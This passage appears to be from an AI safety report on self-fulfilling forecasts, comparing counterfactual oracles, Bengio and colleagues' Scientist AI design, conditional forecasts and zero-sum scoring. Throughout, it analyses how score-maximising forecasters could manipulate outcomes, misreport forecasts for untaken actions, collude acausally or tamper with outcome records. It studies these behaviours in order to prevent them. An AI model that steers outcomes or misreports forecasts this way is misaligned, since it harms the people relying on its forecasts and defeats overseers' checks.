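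Krueger and colleagues give two reasons why learners trained with an outer loop sacrificed present reward. First, an outer loop can reward results over several steps, even if each learner considers only the present one. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over a chosen number of steps, learners in the prisoner's dilemma sacrificed present reward only if that number was more than one. Second, they suggest that population-based training picked up a correlation, because it produced sacrifices even when it compared learners after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is collecting the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the comparison takes place.

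Their third environment imitated a news site. A small neural network predicted which type of article each visitor would click and used its predictions to choose the top story. They designed the simulated visitors to become more interested in the topic they were shown, and more or less likely to return depending on how much the story suited them. The network could therefore improve its accuracy by learning visitors' tastes, or by changing those tastes and driving away the people who were hard to predict.

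Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with ordinary training and 20 with a population of 20 networks, in which they copied the best networks every ten steps. This selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also changed visitors' interests faster and further, and the mix of visitors faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of visitor remained. At equal accuracy, selection caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

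To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates learners among environments as described earlier. It worked in most versions of the small tests, although learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time when the population was small and selection was frequent. It did not work well on the simulated news site, and the researchers concluded that such settings need other remedies.

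These experiments used tiny learners in artificial environments, and nobody appears to have published a replication with current language models. They are good evidence that selection can expose such an incentive, but they don't show how often this happens in deployed systems.

In the bank example, this could happen by accident. Suppose a developer retrains several forecasters with a stop-gradient, tries each on a separate group of live banks and keeps the one with the best score. An accurate forecaster that has settled at 10 per cent has an expected quadratic score of 0.82. One that exaggerates and forecasts 100 per cent has an expected score of 0.892, so the developer would keep it, although 94.6 per cent of its banks suffer runs.

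## Can a forecaster be trained to leave its own influence out of account?

Retraining pulls a forecaster towards a fixed point because each new score depends on how readers reacted to the last forecast. A developer who wants the model to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast could publish most forecasts and train it only on a few that are kept hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a "counterfactual oracle". Bengio and colleagues instead propose a model that learns what each possible forecast would cause. Ordinary program code outside the model would then choose which forecast to publish.

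### How a counterfactual oracle works

Suppose the newspaper asks its AI whether a bank will suffer a run by Friday.

1. The AI commits to a forecast.
2. A random draw that the AI can't predict then decides whether to hide the forecast. The chance is small, say 1 in 100.
3. If the draw doesn't hide it, the AI receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the forecast.
4. If the draw hides it, nobody reads it. An automated system waits until Friday, checks what happened and rewards the AI using a proper scoring rule.

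The reward is therefore *I* × *S*, where *S* is the usual score and *I* is 1 for a hidden forecast and 0 for a published one. When the forecast is hidden, the chance of a run is the baseline 20 per cent whatever the AI reports, so reporting 20 per cent gives the best expected reward. This holds even for an AI that maximises its reward and knows exactly how depositors would respond, because it gets no reward when they read its forecast.

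The simulation with 26 fictional companies, described earlier, tested this design. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. The simulation's formula implies a mean squared error of about 19 on published forecasts if each company is forecast equally often. More training wouldn't reduce this error, because the network has already learned what it was trained to predict.

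The method works only for questions that someone can resolve while the forecast is hidden. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they must still try the treatment when they don't see the forecast. Otherwise there is no outcome to score the forecast against.

### What hidden cases add to historical training

Under historical training, every policy reports 20 per cent for old banks, so all policies have the same expected score. A counterfactual oracle also trains on live banks, where the AI has good reason to expect that people will read its forecast. Hudson and Treutlein note that this can produce a different model from historical training. An AI that had learned to report a fixed point whenever it expected readers would score worse in the rare cases when nobody reads its forecast.

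| Forecast for a live bank | Expected quadratic score if the forecast is hidden |
|---|---|
| 20% (no-influence forecast) | 0.68 |
| 10% (lowest fixed point) | 0.66 |
| 90% (highest fixed point) | −0.30 |
| 100% (what a score maximiser would publish) | −0.60 |

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes the design as ordinary supervised learning, except that the model keeps learning while in use and the live cases it trains on are chosen at random. Dai quotes an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the model can't behave differently on training cases and published ones, because the selection happens after the forecast. This is an advantage over training on an archive, which a capable model may be able to recognise as old.

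### The cost of hiding forecasts

The model learns only from hidden forecasts. Suppose the developers want to know whether the right forecast for a certain type of bank is 10 or 20 per cent. With 64 hidden cases, the observed share of banks with runs has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the two forecasts are two standard errors apart. If the newspaper hides 1 forecast in 100, it must make about 6,400 forecasts to collect 64 hidden cases. Hiding 1 in 10 reduces this to 640, but readers go without a tenth of the forecasts. For questions about next year, the developers also have to wait a year for each score.

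Hiding forecasts can also do harm. In the intensive care example, doctors give extra care only when they see a high forecast. A hospital that hid the forecasts of 10 patients in every 1,000 would expect nine of those 10 to die instead of two. The developers could hide fewer forecasts by training on old records first, but they would still need to hide some to correct a policy that appears only when the model predicts that its forecast will be read.

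### When a hidden forecast gets out

If the draw hides a forecast on an important question, the editors may still want an answer, so they may ask the AI again, perhaps in different words, and print the second forecast. The system then scores the hidden forecast on an outcome that the printed one influenced.

Suppose the editors do this for half of the hidden forecasts, and the AI gives the same answer *p* both times. The chance of a run in hidden cases is then the average of the 20 per cent baseline and *f*(*p*), and training settles at about 16.8 per cent. If the editors always ask again, the chance is *f*(*p*), and training that starts from the baseline leads to the fixed point of 10 per cent, as retraining does.

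Answers to related questions can also reveal a hidden answer. If the newspaper hides the forecast of a run but prints a forecast that the regulator will rescue the bank, depositors may guess that a run was forecast too. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design lets one draw cover several questions, so a developer could hide all the related answers together. But the developer would have to know in advance which answers could reveal others, and a capable model might find connections that the developer missed.

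Hiding forecasts also does not make a forecaster myopic. In the earlier example, the AI could make its next question easy by overstating the chance that a bank had made a loss. This lowered its first score by 0.08 and raised its second by 0.5. If a separate 1-in-100 draw hides each forecast, the expected drop in the first score is 0.0008. The expected rise in the second is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.005, because the first forecast must be published to affect the second question and the second must be hidden to be scored. A non-myopic forecaster therefore still gains by overstating. Ordinary gradient descent does not reinforce this behavior, but a developer who selected among counterfactual oracles by their total scores would favor it.

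A further difficulty came up in the comments on Dai's post. Dai had argued that self-fulfilling forecasts could not arise if a secure system compared each hidden answer with an independently recorded outcome. Alex Turner objected that the recording system is a physical object, which a capable model might influence. Dai came to agree that a model trying to make its answer match the recorded outcome more closely might change the outcome if it found a way. Developers want a model that treats the outcome as beyond its influence even when it is not. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the hiding works, so developers can't use hidden cases to tell them apart.

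### Several oracles at once

Like the two newspapers' AIs earlier, no-influence forecasters that read each other's forecasts can end up at a fixed point. Hiding forecasts at random does not prevent this if each newspaper chooses independently which ones to hide. When the first newspaper hides a forecast, the second still publishes its own in 99 cases out of 100, so the first AI learns to predict what happens when people have read the second's forecast. Both forecasts are hidden in only 1 case in 10,000.

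Armstrong and O'Rourke anticipated this problem for a user who asks a second oracle after the first one's answer is hidden. The user wants the probability that holds when both answers are hidden. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that separate developers would have to share one random draw. Sharing it would restore the rate to 1 in 100, but competing newspapers would have to agree to withhold the same forecasts at the same time.

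Suppose instead that each oracle predicts what would happen if it did not exist but the others did. With two oracles, each predicts as if the other were alone and reporting 20 per cent, so both report 15.8 per cent. With three, each predicts as if there were only two, and reports 12.9 per cent. With five, each reports 10.6 per cent. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that a group of such oracles uses its combined computing power to search for a fixed point.

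Armstrong also warned in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* that two counterfactual oracles that reason acausally could cooperate through the contents of their published answers, each helping the other to a higher reward. He added that whether they would depends on their decision theories, their incentives and the security around them. One commenter suggested that each oracle should assume its algorithm returns a blank answer wherever it runs, including inside other oracles' predictions. This would stop the chain of oracles predicting one another, but nobody in the discussion explained how to train a model to reason this way.

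### Other worlds a forecaster could describe

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a forecaster that works out its answer in an internal model of a world where the forecast stays hidden, so no forecast has to be hidden in reality. Readers therefore get every forecast, but there are no hidden cases whose outcomes would show whether the internal model was right. Holtman explains that people might want such a forecast because they ask an oracle about future risks in the hope of preventing them, so they want its warnings to be self-defeating.

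Oracles would not interact if they made predictions for an imagined world in which nobody can build an oracle. But that world is very unlike ours, and Hudson and Treutlein point out that a developer can't collect training cases from it. It is also unclear what counts as an oracle, since trading programs and human commentators make forecasts that influence markets too. A commenter suggested a world in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. That world would be more like ours, and its people would have no reason to build a second oracle, but it would still need something like a law of nature to keep every prediction unread.

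Replacing the model's own forecast with a simpler oracle's keeps the imagined world close to the real one, but the model's answer then depends on the substitute. Raising the simpler oracle's forecast for the bank from 20 to 65 per cent raises the model's from 15.8 to 66 per cent. Hudson and Treutlein therefore warn against letting the model influence the choice of substitute.

They would prefer a model that doesn't know it exists, because it could not set out to influence anything. To build one, developers would have to remove every trace of the model from its training data, or find and delete its knowledge of itself after training. Both are hard to do reliably and could make its other forecasts worse. Developers could more easily train a model to describe a world where its forecast is hidden, but that model may still know it exists.

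For language models, a developer could use the prompt to describe a world in which nobody reads the forecast. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this description may imply more than the developer intends. People seldom ignore a powerful forecaster, so a model told that they did might infer that something had gone badly wrong. For example, suppose a model assigns a 1-in-1,000 chance to a takeover by a hostile AI, after which nobody would read the forecast, and a 1-in-10,000 chance to people ignoring the forecast if there is no takeover. Learning that nobody read the forecast would raise its estimate of a takeover to about 91 per cent, and it would then predict events in a world where a hostile AI had taken over.

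Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a world where people had agreed to ignore the forecast if a random number generator gave a certain result. If that result came up 1 time in 100 and nobody could tamper with the generator, the estimate of a takeover would stay at 0.1 per cent. If the model predicted that a hostile AI would rig the generator, the estimate would still rise to about 9 per cent. Other forecasters in the imagined world might also predict the ignored answer and publish their predictions. Hubinger and colleagues are therefore generally pessimistic about this approach and think the imagined world probably must contain no powerful AI.

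Another proposal is to ask only about the past, where a forecast can't change the outcome. The questions could cover the time between the model's latest training data and its creation, but this leaves few useful questions. They could instead describe a past that differs from the records, but the model's predictions might keep reverting to what really happened. Either way, the model has information that it came to exist, which might skew all its predictions about the past towards events that lead to its creation.

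### Restricting the possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a short list of answers that its users consider safe. This limits how much the oracle can do with one answer, but an answer can still be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

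The bank question fails this test. If the newspaper prints nothing, "no run" is the best answer, because it is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose depositors react to the answer "run" as they would to a forecast of 100 per cent, and to "no run" as they would to a forecast of 0. If the newspaper prints the answer, "no run" is right 91.9 per cent of the time and "run" 94.6 per cent. An oracle that maximises its chance of being right would therefore answer "run", even though it is limited to two answers.

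### Predicting the effects of a forecast without choosing it

The nonprofit LawZero released Scientist AI, a design by Bengio and colleagues. Its Predictor is a model that only estimates probabilities, and program code called the Scaffold uses these estimates to decide what to publish. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this design with today's assistants. Developers train an assistant to please its users, which teaches it to take the effects of its answers into account.

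The Predictor avoids having to search for a fixed point by answering a separate question for each possible forecast, such as "What is the chance of a run if the newspaper prints 20 per cent?" In the notation of causal reasoning, with *Q* for the Predictor's estimate, a perfect answer is

*Q*(run | do(printed forecast = 20%)) = 15.8%

The word "do" means that someone sets the forecast to this number, which is different from finding out that a forecaster chose it. If you learned that a good forecaster had printed 90 per cent, you would infer that the bank was already weak. You would learn nothing about the bank's past if someone set the printed forecast to 90, though the forecast might still frighten depositors.

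Training has a single target answer for each of these questions. Before training, the developers fix a data set and a prior, which is a set of starting probabilities for different accounts of how the world works. Probability theory then determines exactly one updated probability, called the posterior, for each question the data can bear on. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its minimum only when all the Predictor's answers equal the posterior. The bank's three fixed points don't make this target ambiguous, because the Predictor only has to estimate what would follow from printing 10, 60 or 90 per cent, not select one of them.

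### Letting the Scaffold choose

The Scaffold uses the Predictor's answers to look for a fixed point. If it finds several, it must choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. A separate check, the Guardrail, withholds a forecast if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold, compared with releasing nothing. (The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].) In the table, the harm is a bank run and the threshold is 1.

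| Fixed point | Change in log-odds from the 20% baseline | Guardrail's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.81 | Release |
| 60% | +1.79 | Withhold |
| 90% | +3.58 | Withhold |

This determines a choice that depended on a starting guess or a search method in earlier designs, as long as the Predictor has an accurate model of how depositors will respond.

Choosing a rule is harder when no fixed point exists. Bengio and colleagues then allow the Scaffold to release the forecast with the smallest gap between the published number and the predicted result. In the intensive care case, that forecast is exactly 70 per cent, which the score maximiser also chose, and 90 per cent of the patients die. The Guardrail would not block it, because 90 per cent would also die if the hospital released nothing. Under a rule that minimised deaths, the hospital would release a number above 70, but that forecast would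 be at least 50 points too high. Auditors can see which rule the hospital uses, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up to save lives.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Guardrail is based on the assumption that withholding a forecast is the cautious option. This assumption is reasonable for a newspaper but often not for a hospital warning system.

### Training without consequences

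Bengio and colleagues also require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning it must not favour a Predictor because of what its forecasts would bring about. This rules out rewarding forecasts for their effects, and the live selection that caused problems in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Developers cannot even choose between saved versions of the model by how well each performed in use, though they can record what happened after deployment and add it to the data for a later training run. Companies usually drop products that do badly, so meeting this requirement over several generations of models would take unusual discipline.

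The formal definition compares futures that are equally likely under the prior and share the same past. In one of the paper's examples, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If the published chance of moving up is between 25 and 75 per cent, it becomes the actual chance, so any forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. A forecaster could bring the number to 10 by publishing 75 per cent whenever the number is below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is above.

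A consequence-invariant forecaster can't do this. Swapping "up" and "down" gives an equally likely world, so if it publishes 75 per cent at 5, it must publish 25 per cent at −5. It could still pull the number towards zero from both sides, since that behaviour looks the same after the swap. The condition therefore rules out only some kinds of steering. It protects the bank less directly, because a run and no run are not equally likely, so they can't simply be swapped.

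The posterior meets this condition exactly, but a partly trained model may not. The paper therefore requires only that the training process treat models alike if they differ only by such a swap. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is hard to check from a model's behaviour.

### The safety bound

A partly trained Predictor can be dangerous by accident. To limit the chance of this, Bengio and colleagues first choose a harmful event and an acceptable increase in its log-odds. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it with the Guardrail would increase the log-odds by more than that, compared with never releasing a forecast. Their theorem states that at every step of training

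probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>

Both factors depend on sorting possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior.

- *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the model's parameters are random.
- *C*<sub>bad</sub> is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

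If, in every band, at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous and training multiplies that share by no more than 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most 1 in 10,000. The proof only multiplies these two factors in each band and averages the results over the bands. Showing that both factors are small is the difficult part, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice.

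They argue that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which requires the Guardrail to wrongly approve all 10,000 turns. If 1 per cent of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

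Treating a network's errors as independent is unreliable here, because the same parameters produce all its answers. If 1 Predictor in 1,000 had a flaw that made it overlook this kind of harm, 1 in 1,000 would be dangerous, however many turns the harm took. The appendix covers a version of this problem: dangerous errors would be much more common if they lay along directions in which a model can change a lot with little effect on its loss.

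The argument for a small *C*<sub>bad</sub> is that no training signal favours dangerous Predictors. This is a good reason not to expect training to search for them, but danger could still be linked by chance to something that training does reward. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for dangerous behaviour in many models with similar losses. Such tests could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but could not prove it.

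The bound is also less suited to self-fulfilling forecasts, because it was designed for harms that no single mistake is likely to cause, and one printed forecast can start a bank run. It measures danger using the posterior's probabilities, so it doesn't protect against hazards that the data don't reveal. It covers only one Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave several interacting Predictors to future work, so the problem of the two newspapers remains open.

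### Learning about forecasts that the model has never published

To choose between 10 and 90 per cent for the bank, the Scaffold needs information about the effects each forecast would have. But the fixed data set contains no forecasts published by the finished Predictor. According to the paper, causes work the same way in the future as in the past, so the Predictor can still apply what it learned about readers of other forecasts. However, depositors might react differently to an AI's forecast than they did to a columnist's, and the records may not show the difference.

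Bengio and colleagues also suggest creating small artificial cases in which a prediction affects its own outcome and adding the results to the training data. This would supply some of the variation that historical records lack. The Predictor could learn from these cases what it means for someone to set a forecast, but not how much a forecast of 90 per cent would frighten depositors.

A unique training target can therefore still be wrong. Suppose the trained Predictor is equally confident in two accounts of how depositors behave. In one, printing 20 per cent lowers the chance of a run to 15.8 per cent, and in the other the chance stays at 20 per cent. The Predictor's posterior estimate is then 17.9 per cent, which is wrong under either account. If the archive can't separate the two accounts, the weight each one gets depends on the prior. The design removes the ambiguity about which policy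 the Predictor should follow, but not the uncertainty about how people respond.

The paper lists requirements with arguments for them and reports no experiments. Each record in the data must be labelled either as a direct observation or as a claim that someone made, but the paper does not specify an algorithm for preparing the data this way. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the paper as a formal safety case. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Bengio, the near-term plan is to use the Predictor as a guardrail on other AI systems.

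The design does not start from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning one with their objective could provide early evidence. A useful test would be to train such a model on artificial cases with some response functions, then ask it what various published forecasts would cause under others. This would show whether it had learned how published forecasts affect outcomes in general or only the effects in its training cases.

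## Do conditional forecasts and competing forecasters remove the problem?

A conditional forecast states what will happen if people take a given action. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, projects temperatures for each of several emissions scenarios, so it doesn't have to guess how governments will react to its report. For the intensive care patients, a conditional forecaster would report a 90 per cent chance of death without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. Both forecasts stay correct whatever the doctors do, although no single unconditional forecast could be accurate. But the forecasts still influence which action people choose, so a forecaster that maximises its score may gain by misreporting one of them.

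### When conditioning removes the influence

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij work out when a conditional forecast stays correct after publication. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Conditioning on the action separates the forecast from the outcome if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. A correct conditional forecast then always exists, and it stays correct when published. They also prove that if the diagram does not separate the two, some world that fits the diagram has no correct conditional forecast.

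Conditional forecasts can still affect the outcome, as the bank run shows. Suppose the newspaper prints two forecasts, one assuming the regulator lends to the bank and one assuming it doesn't. Depositors read both, so the forecasts still affect the run whatever the regulator does. Conditioning on what the depositors do would remove this effect, but it would also make the forecast useless, because a run is many depositors withdrawing at once. Conditional forecasts work better for decisions that one person or institution makes, such as which treatment to give.

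The list of actions also has to be detailed. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks only which restaurant to visit. The forecaster could still predict a disappointing meal and so lead the diner to order something cheap. A detailed list may be very long, but the user can split it in half, keep the half with the better forecast and repeat. This takes ten comparisons for 1,024 actions.

### A reason to misreport the better action

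Othman and Sandholm showed the new incentive in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Suppose plan A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and plan B 25 per cent. The user picks the plan with the higher forecast. The logarithmic rule scores only that plan's forecast, because nobody sees how the other plan would have turned out.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Plan taken | Expected logarithmic score |
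|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562 |

The forecaster gains 0.131 by understating plan A's chance of success, because plan B's result is easier to predict. The user's chance of success falls by half. The forecast for plan B is accurate and nobody tries plan A, so nobody can tell from the records that the forecast for plan A was false.

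Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule prevents this if the user always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer does not have to say which outcomes are good. In simulations, *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) found that most learning agents in this position still gave reports similar to those of honest agents, but some learned to understate selected actions.

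Intensive care doctors given conditional forecasts would choose the treatment with the lower predicted death rate. Honest forecasts lead them to give extra care, 20 per cent of patients die, and the expected quadratic score is 0.68. If the forecaster predicts a death rate of 90 per cent without extra care and 95 per cent with it, the doctors withhold the care, 90 per cent die, and the expected score rises to 0.82. The score maximiser that published a single number also caused a 90 per cent death rate, but its forecast of 70 per cent was visibly wrong. Here the forecast for the chosen treatment is exactly right, so a calibration check would not detect the problem.

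Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can reward dishonest forecasts even for the action people take. Suppose a user takes plan B only if the forecast for plan A is at most 40 per cent and the forecast for plan B is at least 40 per cent. Reporting 40 per cent for both gives an expected squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for honest forecasts, although the forecast for plan B is 15 points too high. This user behaves oddly, since honest forecasts would never lead to plan B. The theorem shows that no ordinary rule works for every way forecasts might influence actions, so a designer has to know or control something about how people choose.

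### Choosing actions at random

A user can test every forecast by sometimes taking an action that looks worse. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, prove that a scoring system can reward honesty about all actions, whatever the chances of choosing each, only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The user must also divide the score by the probability of the action taken:

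score = *s*(forecast for the action taken, outcome) / probability of taking that action

Here *s* is a strictly proper scoring rule. Chen and colleagues compare the user to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will neglect the questions they think the assistant is unlikely to mark, unless those questions are worth correspondingly more.

Suppose the user takes the better-looking plan 95 per cent of the time and the other plan 5 per cent. If the score is not divided by the probability of taking the chosen plan, the false forecasts still have a better expected logarithmic score (−0.580) than honest ones (−0.687). With the division, the probabilities cancel and the expected score is the sum of the scores for both plans, which is better for honest forecasts (−1.255) than for the false ones (−1.479).

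Choosing actions at random also helps retraining. Boeken and colleagues prove that if every action has some chance of being taken, and the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast once the forecast's conditions are fixed, one refit gives correct conditional forecasts and further refits leave them unchanged. In the intensive care example, the forecasts would stay at 90 and 20 per cent after the first refit, whereas a single forecast kept alternating between those numbers.

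The drawback is that people must sometimes take actions they expect to be bad. If a hospital withheld extra care from 5 per cent of 1,000 patients, 45 of those 50 would die instead of 10. A smaller probability would put fewer patients at risk, but the hospital would need more cases to learn anything about withholding care. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to an action that is bad enough, and may not know their exact probability of choosing each action.

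*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something the user can observe for every action. For example, a hospital could ask independent doctors to rate both treatments, then score the forecaster on how well it predicted the ratings. The hospital could then always give the treatment with the better predicted rating. But the forecaster would be predicting the doctors' opinions, which are useful only to the extent that they reflect the patients' chances.

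### Changing what the score rewards

Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions that change the score. One scores the forecaster by how good the outcome is for the user. The forecaster then scores best when the user takes the best action, but gains nothing by reporting an accurate probability for it. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a reward for accuracy, which must be small enough that the forecaster can't gain by causing a worse action.

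For the intensive care patients, if survival is worth 1 and death 0, extra care raises the expected value from 0.1 to 0.8, so a bonus of at most 0.5 is safe. With a bonus of 0.5 × (1 − squared error), the average total is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 1.22 for honest forecasts and 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.91, or about 0.56, for the false forecasts of 90 and 95 per cent.

Related proposals ask the expert to recommend an action. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, the user follows the recommendation and pays the expert based on their forecast and the outcome. Chen and colleagues suggest that a company choosing between solar and wind power could give one expert a share of the profit. Advice is easier to score if it can't affect the event being forecast. For example, advice to carry an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows that in such cases a user can judge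 a recommendation by the value it would have produced, even without following it.

Rewarding a forecaster for results requires a good measure of those results. If the hospital counts only deaths on its wards, a forecaster that maximises its reward has an incentive to give advice that moves dying patients elsewhere. Hudson also warns that an outcome might change what the user wants or impair the user's ability to report it. Rewarding results also gives up much of the appeal of a system that only predicts, because the forecaster now has a stake in what happens.

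Boeken and colleagues' other solution removes the reward for predictable outcomes. If an event has probability *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected squared error is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster should be judged only on the first term, but *q* is unknown. Suppose a share *r* of *n* similar cases with the same action had the outcome. The user can then score the forecast with

(*r* − *p*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1)

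which on average equals (*p* − *q*)². For example, if the forecast is a 20 per cent death rate and 15 of 50 patients die, the estimated error is 0.01 − 0.21/49, or about 0.006.

Under this score, the forecaster that understates plan A and the honest one both have an expected error of zero, so lying no longer reduces the expected error but doesn't increase it either. The same score would stop the bank-run forecaster from preferring 100 per cent to 90, but it would give no reason to prefer the fixed point at 10 per cent to the one at 90. It also requires several similar cases for each action taken, which a hospital may have but a newspaper writing about one bank does not.

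### Making forecasters compete

Hudson keeps a symmetric scoring rule and lets the user always take the best-looking action, but scores two or more forecasters against each other. If the user takes action *a*, forecaster *i* receives

score of *i* = *s*(*i*'s forecast for *a*, outcome) − average of *s*(*j*'s forecast for *a*, outcome) over the other forecasters *j*

The scores always add up to zero. An easily predicted action raises everyone's accuracy equally, so it gives nobody an advantage. In Hudson's main version, the user also believes the most favourable forecast for each action. The table shows this version for plans A and B with the logarithmic rule.

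| First forecaster (A, B) | Second forecaster (A, B) | Plan taken | First forecaster's expected score | Second forecaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | B | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | B | −0.253 | +0.253 |

If both forecasters understate plan A, either can gain 0.223 by switching to the honest forecast. The user then takes plan A, and the other forecaster is penalized for understating the plan.

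The proof generalises this reasoning. It assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities and that they are in equilibrium, meaning none can gain by changing its own forecasts. With two forecasters, each can guarantee a score of zero by copying the other. Since their scores add up to zero, both must expect a score of zero in equilibrium.

Suppose a forecaster overstates an action so much that it looks better than the best action really is. The user then takes an overstated action, and another forecaster can report that action's true probability without changing the user's choice. That other forecaster would expect a score above zero, so this can't be an equilibrium. Now suppose no forecaster overstates an action this much, but one understates the best action. Another forecaster can report the best action's true probability, which makes the user take it, and would again expect a score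 above zero. So in every equilibrium, all forecasters are honest about the best action and the user takes it.

Hudson also proves that zero-sum rules of this kind are the only symmetric rules that can achieve this. He infers that the incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build it in.

The result guarantees less about actions the user doesn't take. Forecasts for those actions can be wrong in equilibrium, although a large enough error gives a rival forecaster a reason to get the action chosen and profit from the error. To reward honesty about more actions, the user can choose at random among those that look acceptable. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires the user to take a catastrophic action. A user who is reluctant to ignore the less favourable of two forecasts can average them instead, which also works if the user's preferences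 meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more forecasters, Hudson proves the result for averages only if the forecasters can act as a group or the user sometimes leaves one out at random.

### What the experiments found

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on the networks described earlier, which predicted the results of eight actions for a simulated decision-maker. He created the competition in two ways. In the "exact" version, a network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, he used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same network. He then adjusted each forecast in turn while holding the other fixed.

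| Training from the start | Accuracy on the chosen action | Accuracy across all eight actions | Benefit to the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring, with credit for influence | Highest | Rose, then fell sharply | Levelled off early |
| Either zero-sum version | Lower | Kept improving | Kept rising |

The manipulative network was therefore the most accurate on chosen actions. The differences between ordinary scoring and each zero-sum version were statistically significant.

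In networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker, the exact version removed the behaviour about as quickly as blocking credit for influence, which Hudson used as a stand-in for historical training. The dropout version removed it faster, levelled off at higher accuracy and led to better results for the decision-maker. Its advantage was statistically significant over blocking credit but not over the exact version. The results changed little when he used the quadratic rule, averaged the forecasts or sampled more than two of them.

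It is unclear why small disagreements helped. Hudson first guessed that they led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions. In the later version, he suggested that the more accurate forecaster gains when the decision-maker takes the action it is better at predicting, and that this lets training progress again. Both explanations are speculative, and the experiments used small networks in an invented world.

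### Would copies of one model really compete?

A model and its exact copy don't compete in the ordinary sense, since neither can beat the other. The benefit of training them against each other comes from the gradient. If the user takes action *a* with probability *D*(*a*), the model's expected score against a frozen copy is the sum over all actions of

*D*(*a*) × [model's expected score for *a* − copy's expected score for *a*]

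A small change in the model's forecasts affects both its accuracy and the user's choice, *D*(*a*). The effect on the choice is multiplied by the difference in brackets, which is zero when the forecasts are identical. The gradient therefore rewards accuracy but not influence, much as it would with a stop-gradient. This explains why the exact version behaved like Hudson's stand-in for historical training.

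If a model instead chooses its forecasts by searching for the highest score and reasons acausally, it may conclude that its copy will report whatever it reports. It then expects a score of zero whether both are honest or both lie, as in the first and third rows of the table of scores. Competition therefore gives it no reason to choose honesty over lying, so even a slight preference from another source could decide what it reports.

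Using different models makes the competition more real but weakens the proof, which assumes that everyone knows the same truth. Chen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a market in which each forecaster's score is its improvement on the previous forecast, which is also a difference between two scores. The market gives solar power a two-thirds chance of profiting and wind power a 40 per cent chance. The last forecaster believes that solar's chance is only one-third but agrees with the market about wind.

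If this forecaster reports honestly, the company chooses wind and the forecaster earns nothing, because it has not improved the wind forecast. If it falsely reports that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the forecaster expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. It gains by steering the company towards the question it knows more about than the other forecasters do. Hudson's dropout networks disagreed slightly without becoming manipulative, which is encouraging, but models built by two different companies could differ much more.

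Zero-sum scoring also changes nothing if developers apply it only to historical records. In each record, the action and the rival's forecast are already fixed, so subtracting the rival's score does not change which forecast scores best.

### When past actions mislead the forecaster

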